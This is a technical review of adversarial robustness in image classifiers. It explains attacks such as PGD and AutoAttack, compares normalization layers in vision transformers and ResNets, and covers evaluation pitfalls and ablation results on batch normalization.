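# Adversarial robustness of vision transformers and the effect of normalization layers

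## Adversarial examples, normalization layers and vision transformers

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine learning model misclassifies it. With images, the change is often too faint for a person to notice. A model's resistance to such changes is called its adversarial robustness, and it depends on the training data, the training method and the architecture. Researchers have come to suspect that normalization layers, which rescale the numbers passing through a network to keep training stable, can reduce robustness.

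The suspicion that normalization layers affect robustness comes from work on convolutional networks, image classifiers that slide small filters across a picture. Most of these networks use batch normalization (BN), and *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability* (Galloway, Golubeva and colleagues, 2019) found that they are easier to fool with BN than without it. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer (ViT), which cuts an image into patches and treats them much as a language model treats words. ViTs use layer normalization (LN), which computes its statistics differently from BN, so the finding about BN may or may not apply to them.

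### Attacks and threat models

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They searched for the smallest change that would make a network assign an image to a chosen wrong class, and found one for every image they tried in every network they studied. The size of these changes alone does not explain their effect. On handwritten digits, adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 (on a pixel scale from 0 to 1) reduced accuracy to 0%. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 left accuracy at 51%, even though it made the digits hardly readable.

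BN did not exist until 2015, so it cannot be the root cause of adversarial examples. At most it makes an existing weakness worse.

Any statement about robustness needs a threat model, the set of changes an attacker may make. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) uses the term a little more broadly, for assumptions about the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The goal may be any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong label (a targeted attack). For images, the capability is usually specified by a norm and a radius ε. The ℓ∞ norm limits the largest change to any pixel value, the ℓ2 norm limits the Euclidean length of the whole change, and the ℓ1 norm limits the sum of the absolute changes. With ε = 0.03 under ℓ∞, the attacker may shift every pixel value by up to 3% of its range.

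A white-box attack uses the target model's weights and gradients. A transfer attack works without them, because the attacker computes the change to the input on a different model, called the surrogate, and hopes that it also fools the target.

Carlini and colleagues call norm-bounded threat models "highly limited" because real attackers have no reason to keep their changes within a norm bound. They still defend these threat models, because a model that fails against tiny bounded changes will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too.

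Given an image x with correct label y and a network with weights θ, the attack is a constrained maximization:

$$\max_{\delta} \; L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert \delta \rVert_p \le \epsilon$$

Here L is the loss, a number that grows as the network puts less probability on the correct label. The attacker really wants the label to flip, but a label has no useful gradient and the loss does. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, took the cheapest route and moved every pixel once by ε in the direction that raises the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size α and returns to the allowed region after each one:

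$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^{t} + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}\, \nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)$$

Under ℓ∞, the projection Π simply clips each pixel value back to within ε of its original value.

In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. This is good evidence that PGD comes close to the true maximum loss for the networks they tested, which were convolutional classifiers of small images, but gradients could still miss a rare point with a much higher loss. An attack can therefore prove that a model is vulnerable but not that it is robust. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly under attack, so it is always relative to a stated attack and threat model. Clean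 accuracy is the same share on unmodified images.

Mądry and colleagues also gave adversarial training its usual form. Standard training minimizes the average loss on clean images. Adversarial training minimizes the average of the worst loss within the allowed region:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\lVert \delta \rVert_p \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \right]$$

In practice, a PGD attack approximates the inner maximum. Each training step attacks the current batch of images, then updates the weights on the attacked versions as if they were ordinary data. The method worked, but it required networks with far more capacity than clean classification alone does. The best network for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, kept 46% accuracy against the strongest attacks tested.

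### What each normalization layer computes

Inside a convolutional network, a batch of images becomes a block of numbers with four axes: N for the images in the batch, C for the channels (one per filter), and H and W for height and width. Wu and He (2018), in *Group Normalization*, showed that the common normalization layers share one formula. For the number at position i,

$$\hat{x}_i = \frac{x_i - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}, \qquad \mu_i = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k \in S_i} x_k, \qquad \sigma_i = \sqrt{\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k \in S_i}(x_k-\mu_i)^2 + c}$$

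The tiny constant c prevents division by zero. The layer then outputs $y_i = \gamma \hat{x}_i + \beta$, where the network learns the scale γ and the shift β. Normalization layers differ in the set $S_i$, the m positions that share a mean and a standard deviation with position i.

| Layer | Positions k in the set | Averages over | Statistics at test time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch normalization (BN) | $k_C = i_C$ | N, H, W | Stored from training |
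| Layer normalization (LN), convolutional network | $k_N = i_N$ | C, H, W | Recomputed for each image |
| Layer normalization (LN), transformer | same image, same token | C | Recomputed for each token |
| Instance normalization (IN) | $k_N = i_N$, $k_C = i_C$ | H, W | Recomputed for each image and channel |
| Group normalization (GN) | $k_N = i_N$, same group of channels | H, W and the group's channels | Recomputed for each image and group |

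GN splits the channels into G groups, 32 by default. With a single group it becomes LN, and with one channel per group it becomes IN.

LN has two rows because the name covers two different computations, as Yao, Cao and colleagues point out in *Leveraging Batch Normalization for Vision Transformers*. LN usually averages over the whole image in a convolutional network, but over the entries of one token (the vector that represents one patch) in a transformer. An attack that changes one corner of the picture shifts the statistics of the whole image in the convolutional version, but at the first LN of a transformer it shifts only the statistics of the tokens it touches. An experiment with LN in a convolutional network is therefore weak evidence about a ViT.

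RMSNorm is a simplified LN that Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, proposed to save computation. It drops the mean and divides by the root mean square of the n entries:

$$y_i = \gamma_i \, \frac{a_i}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} a_j^2}}$$

RMSNorm and LN give identical results when the entries average zero. Omitting the mean subtraction hardly affects clean accuracy. In *IBNorm* (2025), a ViT-Base reached 81.09% with LN and 81.06% with RMSNorm on ImageNet, the standard benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes.

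The choice of normalization layer matters more in convolutional networks. Wu and He trained the same 50-layer network on ImageNet and got error rates of 23.6% with BN, 24.1% with GN, 25.3% with LN and 28.4% with IN. Replacing BN can therefore change clean accuracy as well as robustness, which makes the effect on robustness harder to interpret.

### Fixed and recomputed statistics

BN behaves differently in training and in use. During training, each image's output depends on whichever other images happen to share its batch. That is unwelcome in a finished classifier, so Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, replaced the batch statistics at test time with averages collected over training, the running statistics. With those numbers frozen, the whole layer collapses into a multiplication and an addition:

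$$y = \frac{\gamma}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}+c}}\, x + \left(\beta - \frac{\gamma\, \mathrm{E}}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}+c}}\right)$$

E and Var are the stored mean and variance of the channel, so y depends on the image under test only through x. An attacker who shifts x by some amount shifts y by that amount times a constant that is the same for every image.

LN stores no statistics. Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016) designed it in *Layer Normalization* to perform the same computation in training and at test time, so it calculates a new mean and variance for every input, including adversarial ones.

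For example, a token with the four entries (1, 1, 3, 3) has mean 2 and standard deviation 1, so LN returns (−1, −1, 1, 1), ignoring γ, β and c. If an attack raises the last entry from 3 to 5, the mean becomes 2.5 and the standard deviation about 1.66, and LN returns roughly (−0.90, −0.90, 0.30, 1.51). All four outputs change even though the attack changed only one input, and the output for the attacked entry rises by only about 0.5. A BN layer with a stored mean of 2 and a stored variance of 1 in every channel would return (−1, −1, 1, 3), so only the last output would change, but it would rise by the full 2. LN is not always safer, though, because a token whose entries barely differ has a small standard deviation, and dividing by it magnifies whatever the attacker adds.

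Because BN uses fixed statistics at test time, a trained BN layer can be merged into the convolution before it. This gives a network without BN that computes the same function and has exactly the same adversarial examples. If BN lowers robustness, then, the harm must come from the weights and stored statistics that training with BN produces. This argument does not apply to LN. Ba and colleagues note that LN, unlike BN with fixed statistics, is not a re-parameterization of the original network, so it cannot be merged into the weights. LN could affect robustness both through training and through what it does to the attacked image.

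### A transformer block beside a ResNet block

A ViT first turns the image into tokens. In the Base model with 16×16 patches, an image of 224×224 pixels gives 196 patches. Each patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers, and one learned matrix maps them to a token, also of length 768. The network adds a learned position vector to each token and puts an extra "class token" in front, whose final state will decide the label. The resulting sequence $z_0$ passes through 12 identical blocks, each of which computes

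$$z'_{\ell} = \mathrm{MSA}(\mathrm{LN}(z_{\ell-1})) + z_{\ell-1}, \qquad z_{\ell} = \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(z'_{\ell})) + z'_{\ell}$$

The first LN normalizes each token separately. Multi-head self-attention (MSA) then compares each token with all the others and gives it a weighted average of their contents, with larger weights for closer matches. The "+ $z_{\ell-1}$" is the residual path, which carries the block's input past the attention step unchanged. After a second LN, a small two-layer network (MLP) with GELU, a smooth activation function, processes each token separately. Another residual path closes the block. After the last block, a final LN normalizes the class token, and a classifier predicts the label from it.

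An attack on a single patch enters through the linear patch embedding and, in the first block, reaches the other tokens only through attention. The residual path has no normalization, so any perturbation the attack adds there keeps its original size until it reaches a later LayerNorm.

The standard convolutional counterpart is the residual network, or ResNet, introduced in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015). Its basic block applies a 3×3 convolution, BN, the activation ReLU (which sets negative numbers to zero), a second 3×3 convolution and a second BN. It then adds the block's input and applies ReLU again. The two designs share little besides their residual paths.

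| | ResNet | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Stem (first layers) | 7×7 convolution, then max pooling | One linear map per patch |
| Exchange between positions | Local, through convolutions | Global, through self-attention |
| Normalization | BN after each convolution | LN before attention and before the MLP |
| Activation | ReLU, also after the addition | GELU, inside the MLP |
| Input to the classifier | Average over all positions | Class token |
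| Original training | SGD, weight decay 0.0001, 1.28 million images | Adam, weight decay 0.1, up to 303 million images |

Normalization is only one of the six differences in the table, and any one or several of them could explain a difference in robustness between a ResNet and a ViT. Convolutional networks also don't always use BN. Dosovitskiy and colleagues replaced it with GN in the ResNets they trained for comparison.

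### Three meanings of "the vulnerability carries over"

If BN does make convolutional networks easier to fool, the implications for a ViT depend on why. There are three candidate explanations.

Batch normalization may reduce robustness because it normalizes each image using statistics from its batch during training, then uses fixed averages at test time. A ViT with layer normalization does neither, so it would avoid this loss. If so, replacing batch normalization with group normalization in a convolutional network should restore the lost robustness, and adding batch normalization to a ViT should make it less robust.

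The loss of robustness may instead come from any kind of normalization, regardless of which values the layer averages over. If so, LN would also make a ViT less robust, using GN in a ResNet would not solve the problem, and only a network without normalization layers would avoid it.

The last possibility is that a ViT is fragile because of other parts of its architecture and training, such as the patch stem, attention, the activation function, the optimizer or the amount of data. A ViT could then be as easy to fool as a ResNet with BN even though its LN layers did not contribute, and replacing them with another normalization would have little effect on its robustness.

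More than one of these explanations could be true, and comparing finished models cannot distinguish between them. In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers*, Shao, Shi and colleagues (2021) found ViTs more robust than convolutional networks. This result does not isolate the effect of LN, because they used public checkpoints that different teams had tuned separately. Their main ViTs had also trained on 14 million images before ImageNet, while most of the convolutional networks had trained on ImageNet alone. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) cites a 2021 comparison by Bai and colleagues in which transformers were not inherently more robust under the same training settings. Even with equal training, the networks being compared differ in their stem, attention and activation as well as their normalization. Measuring LN's own contribution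 requires changing the normalization layer while keeping the rest of the network and its training fixed.

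## Measuring robustness so that two models can be compared

Two robust accuracy figures are comparable only if they come from equally thorough attacks under the same threat model. A sound comparison follows these steps:

1. Fix the threat model, with the radius measured in raw pixel values.
2. Choose one or more radii at which both models lose some of their accuracy but not all of it.
3. Run PGD with more and more steps until robust accuracy stops falling.
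4. Run AutoAttack, a standard ensemble of four attacks.
5. Check for gradient masking, a condition in which a model's gradients fail to lead an attack to adversarial examples that exist.
6. Report clean accuracy, robust accuracy and the uncertainty of the difference.

### Threat model and radius

Most papers follow the conventions of *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers. It assumes a white-box attacker and fixes the perturbation radii in advance. The radii are 8/255 under ℓ∞ and 0.5 under ℓ2 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and 4/255 under ℓ∞ for ImageNet.

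An ordinary 8-bit image stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and the software divides these values by 255 before passing them to the network. Multiplying an ℓ∞ radius ε by 255 therefore converts it to grey levels. An ℓ2 radius limits the change across the whole image, so for ℓ2 the table gives the change per value if the attacker spreads it evenly.

| Radius | Change per colour value, in grey levels |
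|---|---|
| ℓ∞, ε = 0.001 | 0.26 |
| ℓ∞, ε = 4/255 ≈ 0.016 | 4 |
| ℓ∞, ε = 8/255 ≈ 0.031 | 8 |
| ℓ2, ε = 0.25, image of 224×224 pixels | 0.16 |
| ℓ2, ε = 0.5, image of 32×32 pixels | 2.3 |

An attack with ε = 0.001 changes each value by about a quarter of one 8-bit level. Saving the attacked image as an 8-bit file would round the change away, so a result at this radius measures the network's sensitivity but isn't evidence about attacks delivered as image files.

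A perturbation of four intensity levels (4/255) is still hard to see, but it is enough to reduce the accuracy of models with standard training to about 0%. This creates a floor effect, where two networks that both score 0% look equally fragile even if one fails at a tenth of a level and the other at a full level. A ceiling effect occurs when the perturbation radius is so small that both networks keep nearly all of their clean accuracy. In either case, the measurement could miss a real difference caused by changing the normalization layer.

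Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation*, had to choose attack radii for comparing 42 pretrained networks, including ResNets and ViTs. They tried ℓ∞ radii from 0.25/255 to 1/255 and chose 0.375/255, because most of the networks kept part of their accuracy there. Under ℓ2 they chose 0.25, since most networks failed at 0.40 and could no longer be separated. For networks with standard training, a sweep below one grey level (1/255) is therefore a sensible start, while adversarially trained networks need the larger RobustBench radii. An accuracy curve over several radii is better than a single point, since the curves of two models can cross.

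### Running PGD until it stops improving

An attack with too few steps, such as ten, can make a fragile vision transformer look robust and so rank two models in the wrong order. Huang and colleagues attacked a ViT-B/16 (the Base model with 16×16 patches) using PGD under ℓ2. Of the images it had classified correctly before the attack, it still classified 60.1% correctly after 10 steps, but 8.4% after 200. A smaller ViT, trained without labels using DINO, lost 2.0 percentage points from the same increase in steps.

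More steps don't help much if the step size is wrong. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found that with a fixed step size the loss usually levels off after a few steps, often below the best value the attack could have reached. Their remedy, Auto-PGD, starts with a step of 2ε to explore the allowed region and shrinks it when progress slows. It also carries over a quarter of the previous movement:

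$$z^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^{t} + \eta_t \, d(g^t)\right), \qquad x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + 0.75\,(z^{t+1}-x^t) + 0.25\,(x^t - x^{t-1})\right)$$

The first formula is an ordinary PGD step of size $\eta_t$, where $g^t$ is the gradient of the loss at $x^t$. Under ℓ∞ the direction $d(g)$ is the sign of the gradient, and under ℓ2 it is the gradient divided by its length.

At set checkpoints, Auto-PGD halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the recent steps raised the loss, or if neither the best loss nor the step size has changed since the last checkpoint. After each halving, the search restarts from the best point so far. The user sets only the number of steps.

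With the usual cross-entropy loss, Auto-PGD beat the best of six PGD variants on 32 of 43 models. On average, it reduced robust accuracy only slightly further, to 54.0%, compared with 54.8% for the PGD variant that most often did best.

Going from 10 to 200 steps costs about 19 times as much computing time, so Huang and colleagues looked for a way to tell from a short attack which models need a long one. For each image they take the margin, the score of the correct class minus that of its closest rival. They then compute the largest drop in margin that the gradient at the clean image predicts within the radius, and use this drop as the unit for three quantities:

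- λ, the margin on the clean image.
- κ, the part of the predicted drop that a one-step attack fails to achieve.
- ρ, called drift, the extra drop that PGD achieves beyond the one-step attack.

The margin left after the attack is

$$m = \lambda + \kappa - 1 - \rho$$

and the image survives if m is positive. Suppose λ = 1.5 and κ = 0.3. If ten steps give a drift of 0.5, then m = 0.3 and the image survives. If 200 steps raise the drift to 0.9, then m = −0.1 and it fails. Only ρ depends on the number of steps, which is why a large drift after ten steps is a warning sign.

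Across the 42 networks, the median drift after ten steps had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the accuracy lost between 10 and 200 steps. The survival rate after ten steps had a correlation of about zero with that loss. In tests on 40 of the networks, drift at one radius also had an average correlation of about 0.6 with the failures that a larger radius caused.

The evidence for this method is still narrow. Nearly all the networks had standard training, and the correlation of 0.81 has a 95% interval from 0.42 to 0.95 after allowing for related architectures. Four adversarially trained networks lost no accuracy between 10 and 200 steps at the chosen radius, so they could not show whether drift predicts such losses. Drift can help researchers decide where to use computing time, but the final comparison still requires the long attack.

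### What each attack in AutoAttack adds

Better step sizes do not fix an unsuitable loss function. Cross-entropy, the loss used to train most classifiers, has a gradient that shrinks as the network grows more confident. Suppose there are two classes, and the correct one leads by 110 in the logits, the raw scores that the network turns into probabilities. The other class then has a probability of about $e^{-110}$, which is too small for 32-bit arithmetic to represent. The gradient becomes exactly zero, so PGD cannot change the input. Dividing every logit by 10 would give PGD a usable gradient again without changing any of the network's decisions.

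Croce and Hein demonstrated this on a published CIFAR-10 model. Its gradients were zero at almost every pixel until they divided its logits by a constant. They therefore proposed the difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss:

$$\mathrm{DLR}(x,y) = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i\neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

Here $z_y$ is the logit of the correct class, and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the largest and third-largest logits. Multiplying all logits by the same positive number scales the numerator and denominator equally, so the loss stays the same.

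AutoAttack combines two versions of Auto-PGD with two older attacks:

- Auto-PGD on cross-entropy, with 100 steps, looks for any wrong label. It is the closest to ordinary PGD.
- Auto-PGD on a targeted version of the DLR loss pushes the image toward each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes in turn. It still works when the logits are very large.
- FAB, also aimed at nine classes, looks for the smallest change that flips the label, where PGD looks for the highest loss within a fixed radius.
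- Square Attack changes the image at random and keeps the changes that help. It uses up to 5,000 queries and no gradients, so misleading gradients cannot stop it.

Each attack runs only on images that the earlier ones failed to break, and an image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail. The following results from Croce and Hein, given as accuracy in percent, show why one attack is not enough. The first model is an ImageNet classifier from Engstrom and colleagues, and the other two are CIFAR-10 defences from Atzmon and colleagues and from Xiao and colleagues.

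| Model | Clean | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engstrom, ε = 4/255 | 63.4 | 31.0 | 27.7 | 28.4 | 46.8 | 27.6 |
| Atzmon, ε = 0.031 | 81.3 | 79.7 | 41.2 | 40.7 | 48.0 | 40.2 |
| Xiao, ε = 0.031 | 79.3 | 40.0 | 32.3 | 79.3 | 20.4 | 18.5 |

Testing with the cross-entropy attack alone would have made the Atzmon model look almost perfectly robust. On the Xiao model, FAB found no adversarial examples, and the gradient-free attack worked best.

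Croce and Hein tested 49 deterministic models from published defence papers. AutoAttack gave 48 of them a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had, and the difference exceeded 10 points for 13. Some models change rank between PGD and AutoAttack. If changing the normalization layer makes the logits larger, PGD on cross-entropy may show a gain in robustness that doesn't exist.

### Gradient masking and randomized models

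Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, also helps detect models whose gradients are misleading. An attack that can use gradients should do at least as well as one that cannot, so a model that resists gradient-based attacks but not Square Attack probably has this problem. Croce and colleagues made AutoAttack print a warning whenever Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond the gradient-based attacks.

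The Xiao model triggers this warning. Its original paper reported 52.4% robust accuracy, but the model's accuracy under AutoAttack was 18.5%. Croce and colleagues then restarted Square Attack 30 times from different random points, and accuracy fell to 7.4%. An evaluator who sees the warning should therefore design an attack for the specific model, known as an adaptive attack.

RobustBench excludes three kinds of model because standard attacks on them are unreliable:

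- Models whose gradients are generally zero, for example because they round their inputs to a few fixed values.
- Models with random components.
- Models that solve an optimization problem for each image they classify.

Random components are a problem because each pass through the network uses a different random draw r. A single gradient shows how to fool the network under one draw, and the next draw may undo the change. The attacker wants a perturbation that works on average, so the attack should follow the gradient of the average loss. It can estimate this by averaging gradients at the same image:

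$$\nabla_x \, \mathbb{E}_r\left[L(\theta,x,y;r)\right] \approx \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \nabla_x L(\theta,x,y;r_k)$$

Croce and Hein used K = 20 and reported the mean accuracy over five runs. They dropped FAB for these models because it stops so close to the decision boundary that a new random draw can easily restore the correct label. On a randomized CIFAR-10 defence from Yang and colleagues, the averaged attack cut robust accuracy from a reported 52.8% to 26.3%.

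A network can also become random by accident. If the evaluator leaves BN in training mode, each prediction depends on the other images in the batch. If dropout is still active in a ViT, it sets a random subset of activations to zero on every pass. Both models should be in evaluation mode before any attack begins.

Even AutoAttack gives only an upper bound on true robust accuracy, and the bound may be tighter for one model than for the other. If model A scores 48% and model B scores 45%, A may be harder to attack with AutoAttack's methods without being more robust. RobustBench therefore lists both the AutoAttack result and the lowest accuracy that any known attack has achieved. Croce and Hein, who introduced AutoAttack, call it a minimal test.

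### Input preprocessing

Most networks receive images only after software has subtracted a mean μ from each colour channel and divided the result by a standard deviation σ. Developers choose both constants before training, so this step is separate from the normalization layers inside the network, but it can still distort a comparison of those layers.

The simplest mistake is to set ε after preprocessing. A radius of 0.03 in preprocessed units equals 3.8 grey levels if σ = 0.5 but only 1.7 if σ = 0.224, so the attack on the second model would be much weaker. Treating preprocessing as the first layer of the model and attacking the raw pixels avoids this problem.

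Preprocessing may matter even then. Kim, Kawano and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision*, derived a bound on how far a change η in the raw pixels can move the output. Let f be the network after preprocessing and $L_z$ its Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which f can magnify a change in its input. The complete model F first divides η by σ, channel by channel, and then applies f. It follows that

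$$\lVert F(x+\eta) - F(x) \rVert_2 \;\le\; L_z \left\lVert \frac{\eta}{\sigma} \right\rVert_2 \;\le\; \frac{L_z}{\sigma_{\min}} \lVert \eta \rVert_2$$

where $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest of the three channel values. The bound is inversely proportional to it. Three sets of constants are common. Many ViTs with ordinary supervised training use the Inception constants, CLIP models (which learn to match images with captions) have their own, and ResNets usually come with the ImageNet constants.

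| Constants | σ for red, green, blue | Bound | Relative to Inception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | $2.00\,L_z$ | 1 |
| CLIP | 0.269, 0.261, 0.276 | $3.83\,L_z$ | 1.91 |
| ImageNet | 0.229, 0.224, 0.225 | $4.46\,L_z$ | 2.23 |

With the same $L_z$, a ResNet with ImageNet constants thus has a bound 2.23 times that of a ViT with Inception constants, due to the constants alone. The bound with ImageNet constants is about 17% larger than the bound with CLIP constants.

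The assumption of equal $L_z$ is the weak point, because the first layer of a network can learn larger or smaller weights that completely cancel the division by σ. Any lasting effect of this division must therefore come through training, and the bound cannot predict its size.

Kim and colleagues tested the effect by fine-tuning ViTs with different constants on photographs of cats and dogs and adding random noise to the test images. Under noise, one CLIP model reached 72.7% accuracy with the ImageNet constants, 76.3% with its own and 87.2% with the Inception constants. On clean images, the three versions stayed within two points of each other. For a ViT with supervised pretraining on a larger version of ImageNet, the constants made almost no difference under noise (92.0%, 91.9% and 92.6%), so the effect depends on the pretrained weights. Random noise is also much weaker than an attack, and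 the factor of 2.23 is not a prediction of how much robust accuracy a model would lose. A study that trains its own networks can avoid the problem by using the same constants throughout.

### Sampling error and paired comparisons

A test set is a sample of images, and another sample would give a slightly different result. If a model's robust accuracy is p on n images, its standard error is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

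A score of 48% has a standard error of 1.6 points on 1,000 images, the number that Croce and Hein used for ImageNet, and 0.7 points on the 5,000 images of RobustBench's ImageNet evaluation. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors either way, so a score of 48% on 1,000 images is compatible with a true value from about 45% to 51%.

A comparison of two models can be sharper than these figures suggest, provided that both face the same images. Some images are easy for every model and others are hard for every model. They add noise to each separate accuracy but none to the difference. Only the images on which the models disagree count. If a share a survives only on model A and a share b only on model B, the difference is a − b, and its standard error is

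$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\frac{a+b-(a-b)^2}{n}}$$

Suppose A scores 48% and B scores 45% on the same 1,000 images, where only A is correct on a = 6% of the images and only B is correct on b = 3%. The paired standard error is 0.9 points, so the 3-point difference is more than three standard errors. If each model had been tested on its own random sample of 1,000 images, the standard error would have been 2.2 points, and the same difference could easily be chance.

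Huang and colleagues used the same 994 images for all 42 networks. To compare two fine-tuning methods, they used a paired bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the images at random and recalculates the difference between the methods each time.

None of these calculations accounts for the randomness of training. When Huang and colleagues repeated one fine-tuning method with four random seeds, the drop in accuracy when the attack went from 10 to 200 steps ranged from 37.1 to 41.5 points. A claim about a normalization layer, rather than about two particular networks, therefore requires training each version several times.

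### Clean accuracy and scores without attacks

Robust accuracy also depends on clean accuracy, since an image that the model misclassifies without an attack still counts as a failure. Suppose one model has 80% clean and 40% robust accuracy, while another has 70% and 38%. The first has higher robust accuracy, but under attack it stays correct on only 50% of the images it originally classified correctly, compared with 54% for the second. Changing the normalization layers often changes clean accuracy too, so reporting both numbers helps readers see whether clean accuracy or resistance to attack has changed.

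For adversarially trained models, it also helps to know the clean accuracy of a counterpart with standard training. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 models from RobustBench with such counterparts. On ImageNet, the 30 robust models had on average 8.5 points less clean accuracy than standard models of the same architecture. The average loss on CIFAR-10 was 7.6 points under ℓ∞ and 3.5 points under ℓ2, and on CIFAR-100 it was 17.5 points.

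The ImageNet figure is the most reliable, because Bunzel found a direct architectural match for every model. Across the whole study, 94 matches were only to a related architecture. With direct matches alone, the loss on CIFAR-100 shrinks to 14.0 points. The standard accuracies come from published sources with different training methods, so the gaps do not isolate the effect of adversarial training. The newest robust model in the comparison dates from 2024, and later models may have a smaller gap.

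*Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to measure robustness without attacking the model. The hypothesis is that a robust model is most sensitive where the image has visible structure, such as an object's outline. The method computes one gradient per image, extracts the edges of both the image and the gradient, and scores how well the two sets of edges overlap. It needs only ten unlabelled images, which don't have to resemble the model's training data.

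In tests on 38 models, the score ranked pairs of models in the same order as an attack did about 84% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Shuffling the positions within the gradient lowered the agreement to 62%, so the location of the sensitivity carries information about robustness.

The method is not ready for comparing normalization layers in ViTs. Its scores agreed less with attack results within groups of ViTs than within groups of ResNets, although some of these groups held only two or three models. ViT gradients also tend to break up into patches, which could lower the score for reasons unrelated to robustness. One ViT that ranked first of seven under PGD usually ranked fifth by this score. Wang and colleagues present the score as a complement to attacks, useful for choosing which models to test fully, and say that a general theory linking it to robustness is still an open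 problem.

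## Testing networks with and without normalization layers

The most direct way to measure how a normalization layer affects robustness is to train the same network several times and change only that layer. Every version is trained with the same images, data augmentation, optimizer and number of epochs (passes through the training set), then tested with the same attack. One version should have no normalization, because without that baseline researchers can rank the types of normalization but can't tell whether any of them reduces robustness. The comparison should start with standard training, because adversarial training makes every version more robust and can hide the differences.

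The choice of network matters too. Galloway and colleagues mainly used VGG, a plain stack of convolutions designed without relying on batch normalization (BN). ResNet's development was more closely tied to BN, so removing BN from a ResNet may affect more than normalization.

### What a layer swap leaves uncontrolled

BN lets a network tolerate a higher learning rate, the size of each weight update. A rate that suits the version with BN may therefore be too high for the version without it. Giving each version its own best rate avoids this problem but changes two things at once. If R is robust accuracy and h stands for the training settings, the two designs measure different quantities:

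$$\Delta_{\text{same}} = R(\text{none}, h) - R(\text{BN}, h), \qquad \Delta_{\text{tuned}} = R(\text{none}, h_{\text{none}}) - R(\text{BN}, h_{\text{BN}})$$

$\Delta_{\text{same}}$ isolates the layer's effect, but only at one setting. $\Delta_{\text{tuned}}$ compares the networks that people would use in practice. A claim about BN is most convincing when both differences have the same sign and a similar size.

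Depth is harder to equalize because some networks don't train at all without normalization. Galloway and colleagues could not train VGGs deeper than 13 layers on CIFAR-10 without BN, or deeper than 8 layers in their first attempt on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. Even at 13 layers, one of ten runs did no better than chance, and they reported results from the first three successful runs. Changing the type of normalization can also make training fail. In *Batch Group Normalization* (2020), classifiers with architectures found by automated search reached about 97% on CIFAR-10 with BN but failed to converge with LN or IN.

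Batch size affects BN directly because it determines how many images share each set of training statistics. In the ImageNet experiments of *Batch Group Normalization*, the clean accuracy of a ResNet-50 with BN fell from 76.8% at a batch size of 128 to 66.5% at a batch size of 2. With GN, accuracy stayed between 75.6% and 76.5%. Batch size can also affect robustness. On handwritten digits, Galloway and colleagues found that larger batches made networks with BN less robust, at least for networks up to about 25 layers deep.

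The last complication is that BN usually raises clean accuracy. Researchers can report the share of correctly classified images that are still classified correctly after the attack, or attack only images that every version classifies correctly. They could also look for networks without normalization that match the clean accuracy of networks with BN. *High-Performance Large-Scale Image Recognition Without Normalization* (2021) describes ResNets that do so on ImageNet at a batch size of 1,024. However, these networks need extra regularization, so they differ from an ordinary ResNet in more than the normalization layer.

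### Adding batch normalization to VGG and WideResNet

Galloway and colleagues trained an eight-layer VGG on SVHN with and without batch normalization (BN), five times each, using the same learning rate, batch size and schedule. They then repeated the comparison on CIFAR-10 and added a WideResNet, a ResNet with more channels per layer. The WideResNet with little normalization used Fixup, which sets the initial weights so that residual networks can train without BN. The table gives accuracy in percent.

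| Network and dataset | Normalization | Clean | Random noise | ℓ∞ PGD | ℓ2 PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG8, SVHN | None | 92.6 | 83.6 | 27.1 | 22.0 |
| VGG8, SVHN | BN | 94.5 | 78.1 | 10 | 1.6 |
| VGG8, CIFAR-10 | None | 87.9 | 79 | 52.9 | 65.6 |
| VGG8, CIFAR-10 | BN | 88.7 | 73 | 35.7 | 59.7 |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | Fixup | 94.6 | 69 | 20.3 | 9.4 |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | BN | 95.9 | 58 | 14.9 | 8.3 |

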